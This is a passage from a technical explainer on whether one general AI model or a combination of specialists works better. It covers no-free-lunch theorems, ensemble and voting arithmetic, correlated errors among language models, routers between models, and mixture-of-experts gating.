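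The theorem places no limit on memory or computation, so a larger model would not remove the obstacle, which is not knowing which data are relevant. Separate training doesn't remove it either, because the theorem also covers algorithms that use one dataset and ignore the rest. On the problem in the main theorem, pooling all the data does nearly as well as any method that has no extra information. On another problem, where one source has a strong signal and the others are coin tosses, pooling fails badly. Keeping only the rules compatible with every dataset works much better there, because the coin tosses rule out very little.

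Hanneke and Xu conclude that designing better multitask algorithms requires extra information, such as which sources are most relevant to the target. An engineer who chooses a specialist's training data supplies this kind of information. But the engineer could also give it to a general model by labelling the sources or weighting them differently.

### Must a gain on one task cost something on another?

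In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) derives a trade-off for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a language model using automatic checks of its answers to problems. Liu treats the model as choosing at random among several strategies, with the same probabilities for every problem. Training can make one strategy more likely only by making others less likely. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any improvement in the average success rate must make the model worse at at least one problem.

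This condition is stricter than it may seem. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each of which is the best for one problem:

| Chance of success | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Suppose the model uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its chances of success on the three problems are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. If it switches entirely to C, they become 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, so the average rises from 0.80 to about 0.97 and the chance of success doesn't fall on any problem. Even when each specialist is the best at something, it can be better to replace them with a generalist that is nearly as good at everything.

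A perfect router would do even better, with a success rate of 1.00 on all three problems. Liu also proves that an idealised form of training doesn't reduce success on any problem if each has its own strategy probabilities. The trade-off exists because the problems share one mixture of strategies. Real language models can adapt their approach to each problem, so the assumption of a fixed mixture is too strict.

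Liu's preprint, another single-author work, includes no new experiments on language models and instead compares the theory with published results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. On one set of mathematics problems, training raised the success rate on the first attempt by 14.9 percentage points. When any correct answer in 256 attempts counted as success, the untrained version was ahead by 0.8 points. On a second set of problems, the untrained version never overtook the trained one. Liu calls this evidence indicative, and it doesn't establish how often strategies are exclusive enough to force a trade-off.

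### General or universal intelligence?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect". Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it has to learn. But he considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain and today's large AI models both come close to this.

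They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said humans are bad at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied in their February 2026 paper. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and they deny that humans have either this or the general intelligence that Hassabis describes. They argue that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, limits on time, memory and attention mean it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems, and that people feel general because they are unaware of the problems they can't handle.

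Both sides have a gap in their argument. The ability to learn anything in principle does not determine what a system will learn from limited data, because that also depends on its inductive bias. Goldfeder and colleagues count all possible functions equally when they say that humans handle only a tiny share, but nearly all of those functions have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine that computes them. Their own proposed goal for AI includes only useful tasks.

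The disagreement also has little bearing on how many components a system should have. Hassabis and LeCun agree that a finite system must suit the problems it is likely to face. A single model trained on the wide range of tasks people care about could do this, and so could a collection of narrower models.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a different conclusion from the history of AI. He observes that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems. He says that this always helps in the short term, but that progress later levels off, and that the breakthroughs come from methods that use more computation for search and learning. His explanation, quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay, is that researchers treat computing power as fixed, although far more becomes available in slightly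 more time than a typical research project takes.

Computer vision is one of his examples. Early programs looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or other features that researchers had designed. By the time of the essay, neural networks had replaced these programs. Sutton says the networks performed much better and kept only certain invariances and convolution, which means applying the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture.

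Sutton therefore objects to only some kinds of built-in structure. Convolution makes a strong assumption, that a pattern useful in one part of a picture is probably useful in another. Sutton objects to building in simple theories of things like space, objects and symmetry, because he thinks the world is too complex for them, and he wants methods that can discover such structure themselves. *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson*, agrees that flexible methods have always beaten handcrafted knowledge in the long run, but adds that generalisation is impossible without the right assumptions.

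Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and say that it doesn't conflict with specialisation. As computing power grows, the designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The distinction is fair, because developers can train a specialist with a method that contains almost no knowledge of its subject.

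More resources reduce the advantage of concentrating on one task without removing it. In the earlier calculation, a specialist with the entire budget had a margin of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for a system that divided the budget among ten unrelated tasks. With ten times as many examples, the margins fall to about 0.006 and 0.019. The difference shrinks from 0.040 to 0.013, which may be too small to matter for many purposes.

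The bitter lesson is harder to reconcile with their recommendation to combine specialists into systems with "engineered" coordination. An engineer who decides in advance how to divide a problem, and what each part should pass to the next, builds a theory of the problem into the system. On Sutton's reading of history, this should help at first but later hold the system back, and a system that learns its own division of labour should overtake it. However, Sutton is generalising from past cases and doesn't predict when a particular handmade design will fall behind, so an engineer who needs a working system this year may do well to use one.

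## When does combining several models beat the best of them?

The simplest alternative to dividing a problem by hand is to give the whole problem to several models and combine their answers. This requires a rule for combining the answers, but no theory of how the problem breaks into parts. A well-known result guarantees that such an ensemble helps, but only compared with its average member, so someone who already has the best member needs a stronger reason to run the others.

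### Averaging predictions

Suppose three models predict 8, 10 and 15 for a number whose true value is 10. The ensemble predicts the average, 11, so its squared error is (11 − 10)² = 1. The models' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The ensemble's error is 8.67 lower than that average. The spread of the predictions, meaning their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, is also (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67.

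Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that these numbers always match. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, give their result as a theorem, which in words is:

squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of the members − spread of the predictions

To prove it, let q be one member's prediction, a the average prediction and y the truth. The member's error, q − y, is the sum of q − a and a − y. Squaring it gives:

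(q − y)² = (q − a)² + 2(q − a)(a − y) + (a − y)²

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because a − y is the same for every member and the differences q − a average to zero. The members' average error therefore equals the spread plus the ensemble's error.

Since the spread can't be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. It can still be larger than the best member's, as it is here, where the second model was exactly right. Without that model, the other two predictions average 11.5, which has a squared error of 2.25, lower than either model's. One prediction is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If both were too high, the average would lie between them and have a larger error than the closer one.

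Over many predictions, an ensemble can beat its best model even when the models' errors don't cancel out. Suppose two models take turns being right, so that on every prediction one is exactly right and the other is 4 too high. Each model has an average squared error of 8. The average of their predictions is always 2 too high, so its squared error is 4.

Wood and colleagues warn that people often wrongly cite this theorem as the reason all ensembles work. It holds only for squared error and a plain average.

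### Voting

Models that choose between labels usually vote. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five are right, which has a probability of 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 84%. With more such models, the figure approaches 100%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding models lowers the figure further.

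Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time, both in the half of cases where they all give the same answer and in the half where they err independently. The majority is right 70% of the time in the first half and about 84% in the second, or about 77% overall. Adding more such models can improve only the second half, so the vote can't be right more than 85% of the time.

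Aksu proves a general version of this limit. As a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. Aksu also calculates how many independent voters would show the same variation in their share of correct votes as a correlated committee. For n members whose errors have a correlation of γ, this number is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), which never exceeds 1/γ. In the example, γ is 0.5, so the five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones by this measure, and a thousand would be equivalent to just under two.

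How much combining models helps depends on how their errors are related. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the models' scores follow a bell curve and share a common part. By its formula, combining an unlimited number of models that are each right 70% of the time would still give a wrong answer 23% of the time if the correlation between their scores is 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the error rate would be 30%, the same as for one model alone.

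When models differ in accuracy, a majority vote can do worse than the best of them, even if their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two can outvote the best. If the weaker two are equally accurate, the vote beats the best model only when each is right more than 75% of the time.

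### Bagging, boosting and stacking

Ensemble methods vary in how they make their models differ from one another. Bagging uses random sampling. Given 1,000 training examples, it draws 1,000 at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It trains a model on this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps a hundred times, and then averages the models' predictions or lets them vote. Each model fits slightly different chance patterns in the data, and the resulting errors partly cancel. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also limits each split to a random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike. Bagging helps little when a method produces nearly the same model from every sample.

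Boosting deliberately makes its models differ by training them one after another. In AdaBoost, an early version, every training example has a weight. After training each model, the algorithm raises the weights of the examples that model got wrong until they make up half the total weight. That model is then no better than chance on the reweighted data, so the next one can do better only by getting some of those examples right. The final prediction is a weighted vote, in which a model with weighted error e gets a vote of ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

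For example, suppose nine bowls of oatmeal are numbered from coldest to hottest, and only the middle three are tasty. Each model can use only one temperature cut-off.

| Round | Rule | Wrong about bowls | Weighted error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never tasty | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Tasty from bowl 4 upwards | 7, 8, 9 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Tasty up to bowl 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 0.80 |

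Each rule is right about six bowls, and no rule with a single cut-off does better. Their weighted vote is right about all nine. On bowl 1, the first two rules vote "not tasty" with a combined weight of 0.90, against 0.80 for the third. The ensemble beats its best member because no member can represent a band in the middle. A learning algorithm with a wider hypothesis class could have found the band with one model.

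Gradient-boosted trees, which do well on tabular data, work similarly, but for squared error each new tree learns to predict the difference between the true value and the earlier trees' combined prediction. If the trees so far predict 8 and the true value is 10, the next tree's target for that example is 2.

Stacking trains a model to combine the predictions of members that already differ. The engineer divides the training data into, say, five parts, trains each member on four of them and records its predictions for the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives every example a prediction from a version of each member that was not trained on it. The combining model then learns to predict the true label from these predictions. If the members had been trained on the examples they were predicting, one that had merely memorised them would look perfect.

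Stacking can learn to ignore a bad model, which a plain vote can't, but it needs labelled data. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses a plain vote among three models because a learned combination would need a separate calibration set and could overfit with so few models. Voting can change the answer only where the models disagree. Two of the three disagree on 14.2% of the test examples, with rates ranging from 4.1% on a task where the wording is a strong clue to 26.8% on a more abstract one.

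### How different should the members be?

Researchers call the differences between members diversity, and they have proposed dozens of ways to measure it for classification. According to Wood and colleagues, a 2003 comparison by Kuncheva and Whitaker found that none of the measures it tried was more successful than the others. Wood and colleagues instead start from the ensemble's expected error and break it into parts. Leaving aside noise in the labels, they find:

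expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error that remains after averaging out the effects of the particular training set, and variance is how much a model changes from one training set to another. Diversity measures how much the models disagree, and it doesn't depend on the true labels. The equation holds for squared error and several other measures of error, including log loss, provided the rule for combining predictions suits the measure. For log loss, that rule is a kind of geometric mean.

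Maximising diversity would be a mistake, because changes that make the members differ can also make them less accurate. In the first example, changing the prediction of 15 to 25 raises the spread from 8.67 to 57.56. But it raises the members' average error more, from 9.67 to 76.33, so the ensemble's error rises from 1 to 18.78.

When models vote, the effect of their diversity depends on the correct label. If three of five models are right, they outvote the other two, and the ensemble avoids the error that 40% of its members make. If only two are right, the models disagree just as much, but the three wrong models win the vote and the ensemble is wrong.

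### Several networks or one larger one?

A deep ensemble combines several neural networks, usually with the same design and training data. The networks differ because each starts training from its own random parameters and sees the examples in its own random order. The ensemble usually beats its members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether it also offers anything that one larger network doesn't.

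One study compared a combination of four small image classifiers with a single wider network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of 0.084. They also improved on a single small network on largely the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements. On a newly collected set of similar pictures, both scored 0.210, and the correlation was 0.76.

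Many engineers use deep ensembles because they expect varied members to cope better with unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles did outperform their members on such data, but only by as much as a single network with the ensemble's accuracy on familiar data would be expected to. Combining different network designs didn't change this.

The result covers neural networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, and Abe and colleagues say that it may not apply to random forests or boosted trees. The oatmeal example shows why, since three simple rules together can express something that none of them can express alone. A larger network that matches an ensemble may also be hard to train. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, with a large enough budget, splitting one wide network into several independent thinner ones improves performance. So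 an ensemble may make better use of a given amount of memory, even if a single network can reach the same accuracy some other way.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies might be more promising to combine than copies of one network, if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

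| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

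This matters for voting because scattered errors are easy to outvote. If two of five models are right and the other three each choose a different wrong option, the right answer still has the most votes, but it loses three to two if those three choose the same wrong option.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between models with a correction for accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. The measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If two independent models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they would agree on about 81.3% of them, which is the chance agreement. If they actually agree on 95%, the measure is 0.73. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

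Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The researchers warn that the trend could weaken juries, in which several models judge another model's work.

Neither study shows what causes the similarity, and faulty benchmarks may explain part of it. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Both leaderboards in Kim and colleagues' study use questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge that other researchers have since corrected by hand.

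### Mixing different models or repeating the best one

Language models can do more than vote, because one model can read the others' answers and write a new one. In a mixture of agents, a model called the aggregator does this, sometimes over several rounds. Unlike a mixture of experts, a mixture of agents combines whole models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that such a system, using only openly available models, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a system's answers to reference answers from GPT-4. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, scored lower.

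The improvement could come from using different models or simply from having several answers. To separate the two effects, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, took six answers from the strongest of the six models and gave them to the same aggregator.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Strongest single model, one answer | 53.1 |
| Six different models, combined | 59.1 |
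| Strongest model, six answers, combined | 65.7 |

Both combinations beat the best single model, but repeating that model worked better than mixing it with weaker ones. Li and colleagues then tried three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six answers from the specialist in that subject beat all 13 mixtures they tested. The score also depended on which model combined the answers. In mathematics, the specialist alone scored 69.57%. Combining six of the specialist's answers scored 68.42% when the general-knowledge model combined them and 69.80% when the specialist did.

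Mixing did slightly better when questions from all three subjects were pooled and the system could not tell which subject each came from. The two best mixtures then beat six answers from the best all-round model by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. A system that sent each question to the right specialist would have beaten the mixtures by about three points or more.

Li and colleagues tested about 70 mixtures per subject and found that quality and diversity both improved the result, but quality had the larger effect. They also took 30 answers from one model and added answers from another. Adding a model of similar quality raised accuracy by around 2%, while adding one that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%. Mixing two equal models did not always help, though. In another test with the same pair, six answers from one model beat three from each.

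Evidence from newer models supports mixing a little more when the models are of similar quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, used six models that were right between 74% and 86.5% of the time. A mixed ensemble of three answers beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and the advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

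### Votes among the models of 2026

In practice, engineers often combine models of unequal quality. From a pool of 15 recent models, Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points worse on a mix of easier tests and 10 points worse on a harder one. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for groups in which two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

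Larger groups have had mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models on legal questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures, and *SLMJury* (2026) used juries of three small models to judge whether answers were correct.

| Study | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
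| *Hidden Clones* | 86.29% | 86.70% | 95.06% |
| *SLMJury*, best jury | 89.55% | 89.61% | not given |

The two gains are tiny, and the second probably overstates the benefit because it comes from the best of ten juries. Debate between the small models didn't help either, as no debating group scored higher than its strongest member did alone.

In the legal study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the picture study, five of the 17 models came from one family, and their shared errors could outvote the best model. On the 2.5% of questions where this kind of failure occurred, the best model scored 79% and the vote scored zero. Counting each family once might not solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that accurate models from different families would still share many errors.

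Engineers often decide whether a group of models is worth combining by measuring the correlation between each pair's errors. Chen shows that these correlations are not enough to decide. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. If all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, a majority vote is right 75% of the time. With the same error rates and correlations, all three could instead be right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two wrong on each of the rest, and the vote would be right only 25% of the time.

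Chen therefore recommends measuring how often all the models fail on the same question. A vote, or any other method that returns one of the members' answers, must be wrong on those questions, though an aggregator that writes a new answer could be right. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these failures, and with only 17 cases the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

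Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model in a large group would otherwise fail, because at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only about once in three million questions. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, no model was right on ten of the questions, according to a panel of five language models that graded the answers. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate how many questions at least one model can answer without guessing.

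On the mathematics problems, which had no answer options, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and at least one of the 67 models was right 94.8% of the time. Choosing among their answers could therefore add at most 11.2 percentage points. To gain all of that, a system would have to pick a correct answer on every problem that at least one model got right.

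## How does a system choose the right specialist for each problem?

A router usually has to choose a model before any model has produced an answer, whereas voting selects among answers that already exist. The advantage of routing is that only the chosen model has to run.

In 1976 John Rice described this task as the algorithm selection problem. According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), the aim is to find a mapping from each problem to the algorithm that performs best on it. In Rice's refined model, the mapping uses only certain features of a problem, such as its size, so two problems with the same features get the same algorithm even if they need different ones. The survey adds that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, meaning no program can solve every case.

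Researchers judge a selector by comparing it with the best single algorithm and with a perfect selector. The best single algorithm is the one with the highest average performance over all the problems. A selector is worth using only if it performs better than that algorithm or needs less computation. The perfect selector, often called the oracle, chooses an algorithm that does best on each problem. Researchers can calculate the oracle's score only after running every algorithm on every problem.

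### How accurate does a router have to be?

Suppose half of all questions are about law and half are about medicine. Two specialists each get 90% right in their own subject and 60% in the other, so either one alone averages 75%. If a router sends a question to the right specialist with probability r, the system's score is 90r + 60(1 − r), or 60 + 30r.

| Chance of choosing the right specialist | Score |
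|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75% |
| 2/3 | 80% |
| 4/5 | 84% |
| 1 | 90% |

A general model that scores 80% on both subjects beats the routed system unless r is above 2/3. (This assumes that the questions the router gets wrong are no harder than the rest.)

The router can also use the general model when it is unsure. Suppose it is 95% confident of the subject for 60% of the questions and 55% confident for the rest, and it is right at those rates. If it always chooses a specialist, the system scores 83.7%. If it sends the doubtful questions to the general model, the system scores 85.1%. As before, a specialist is the better choice only when the router's confidence is above 2/3.

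Even a router that always identifies the subject scores below the oracle, which counts a question as solved if either specialist gets it right. If the subject's specialist errs on 10% of questions, the other errs on 40%, and their errors are independent, the oracle scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96%, compared with the router's 90%. The six-point gap comes from questions that only the other specialist gets right, which a router cannot identify from the subject alone.

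### SATzilla

The best-known early success was in propositional satisfiability, or SAT. The task in SAT is to find out whether a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. Different solvers can take very different times on the same formula.

According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), SATzilla was the first selection system to outperform stand-alone SAT solvers. Its 2007 version first runs up to two "presolvers" that its designers chose by hand. If these don't solve the formula within a time limit, SATzilla calculates features of the formula, predicts which of its solvers will do best, and runs that one. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) reports that SATzilla regularly won categories of the SAT Competitions.

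Choosing the right specialist is easier for SAT than for most problems. A solver that runs out of time has obviously failed, so the system can try another. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, a program can check them quickly. By contrast, a language model that is poorly suited to a question usually still gives an answer, which may look as good as a right one.

*Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* proposes a simpler selector that uses k-nearest neighbours. For each new formula, it finds the k most similar formulas with known results and chooses a solver based on how the solvers did on those formulas. The same method has also proved hard to beat for choosing among language models.

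### Choosing by cross-validation

An engineer who needs one model for a whole dataset can choose it by cross-validation on held-out data. The obvious worry is that, with enough candidates, one will score well by luck. Goldblum and colleagues show that this risk is small even with 100 million candidates, using a version of the bound they applied to compressed networks:

error on new cases ≤ error on validation cases + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

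Here N is the number of candidates, n is the number of validation cases, and the bound holds for all candidates at once with probability 1 − δ. With 100 million candidates, 20,000 validation cases and 99% confidence, ln N is about 18.4 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the gap is at most √(23.0/40,000), or about 2.4%. Goldblum and colleagues say it is less than 3.4%, which is true but looser than their printed formula implies. They probably left out the 2 in the denominator, which would give 3.4%.

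The number of candidates matters so little because only its logarithm enters the formula. Squaring the number, to 10¹⁶, raises the limit to just 3.2%.

The same bound shows why broad routing is easier to learn than fine routing. Suppose an engineer sorts questions into eight fixed groups and assigns one of ten models to each. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible routers, so 20,000 labelled questions again give a margin of 2.4%. With 100 groups there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible routers, and the margin grows to 7.7%. If every question is its own group, the labelled questions provide no information about the next one unless the engineer assumes that similar questions suit similar models.

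### Routers between language models

Developers usually train a language model router on a table of past results. Each row is a question, each column is a model, and each entry records whether that model answered correctly and what the answer cost. A program called an encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar wording or meaning have similar lists. From these lists and the recorded results, the router learns to estimate each model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

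Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a common way to include cost. The router chooses the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × estimated chance of being right − λ × cost

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of being right and an expensive one has an 85% chance, and the cheap one costs a tenth as much. If we count the expensive model's cost as 1 and set λ to 0.2, the cheap model scores 0.54 and the expensive one 0.48, so the router chooses the cheap one. At λ = 0.05 the scores are 0.66 and about 0.76, and the choice is reversed.

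*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on the same models and questions. In one part, routers chose among 20 small models on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores, some of which appear below.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 |
| RouterDC (a trained router) | 61.3 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter (a trained router) | 70.3 |
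| Avengers (the best router) | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The best router, Avengers, scored about four points higher than the best single model, while one router scored lower than that model. Avengers was also among the simplest routers. It works mainly by sorting questions into clusters and needs no neural network training. It closed 77% of the gap between the best single model and the best model for each dataset, but only 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. This is like the law and medicine example, in which a router can learn the subjects but not the exceptions.

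Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and kNN was among the best on every benchmark. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

Most of this gap came from questions that few of the models could answer. Routers were 5 to 12 times as likely to choose a model that answered incorrectly on these questions as on others. In the examples Lu and colleagues analysed, routers favoured the models that were strongest overall about as much on these questions as on the rest, even though the correct answers came from a wider range of models. Good routers often disagreed with each other, sometimes on up to 70% of questions, but when they did, each was right about as often as the other.

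Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger encoder, and trained the encoder and router together. These changes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers, leaving them about 13 points below the oracle. With the same data and larger encoder, kNN matched their average without encoder training.

The oracle may be an unrealistic target. As with the two oatmeal specialists, choosing the right model can amount to answering the question, so a small router would need knowledge that one of the large models lacks. The oracle also benefits from lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Lu and colleagues partly checked for this by asking each model ten times and using the majority result, which lowered the oracle's score only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But this check would not remove a lucky guess that a model repeats every time.

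Lu and colleagues suggest that routers might choose better if they used more than the question, such as the start of a model's answer or the model's confidence in a first attempt. SATzilla's presolvers do something similar, since their failure gives the system information before it chooses another solver. The drawback is that the system has to run attempts it may throw away.

### Savings, speed and the GPT-5 router

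Routing can save money even when it adds little accuracy. In the other part of their study, Li and colleagues used 13 leading models of 2025, and GPT-5 was the best on average. The top routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. But several routers did worse than GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, though it chose from its own list of models, so the comparison is not a fair test of its routing method alone.

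Users also care about speed. Li and colleagues estimated response times of 262 and 32 seconds for two models with similar accuracy and cost on one benchmark. A router that selects only on accuracy and cost would rate them nearly equal.

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that good average scores may not be enough. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between faster and slower versions of the model for each request. Users complained, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o, an earlier model, for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

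In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching to stronger models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), so the change is weak evidence about how accurate the router was. But it shows that a company can abandon a router for many of its users for reasons that an accuracy benchmark would not measure.

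### How a mixture of experts chooses

A mixture of experts makes similar choices inside one network, thousands of times in the course of a single answer. In most current language models, each layer has a part that combines information from different tokens and a part, called the feed-forward network, that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the second part with a gate and a set of experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the output of such a layer as:

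y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the gate gives that output. In top-k selection, the gate calculates a score for every expert, keeps the k highest scores and sets the other experts' weights to zero, so those experts don't run.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The gate keeps the first two. One common rule makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score, which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the experts' outputs are 10 and 4, the layer's output is about 8.4. (Real outputs are lists of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same for each.)

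The gate and the experts learn together as the network is trained to predict the next token. The gate has less information to learn from than a router between language models, which is trained on a table of how every model did on every question. The experts that the gate leaves out don't run, so training doesn't show whether one of them would have done better.

This can create a vicious circle in which an expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so the gate sends it still more, leaving other experts almost unused. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, often by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. A well-known version comes from the Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer described in 2022 and which sends each token to one expert. To calculate the penalty, one multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by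 the average probability the gate gives that expert, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With four experts, this gives 1 if they are used equally and 4 if one does everything.

The idea goes back to Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, who published a mixture of experts in 1991. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that in such classical designs, each expert handles its own region of the possible inputs. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues brought to large language networks a sparse version that runs only a few of its many experts for each input. This let a network have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. More recent open-weight models have tended to use more experts and activate a smaller share of them.

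| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen for each token | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. This design is mainly meant to save computation, which doesn't require the experts to specialise in particular subjects. In each layer of OLMoE, a gate can choose from about 4.4 billion sets of eight experts, so a combination of experts may provide the specialised processing a token needs even if none of them is a specialist by itself.

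### Do the experts have recognisable specialities?

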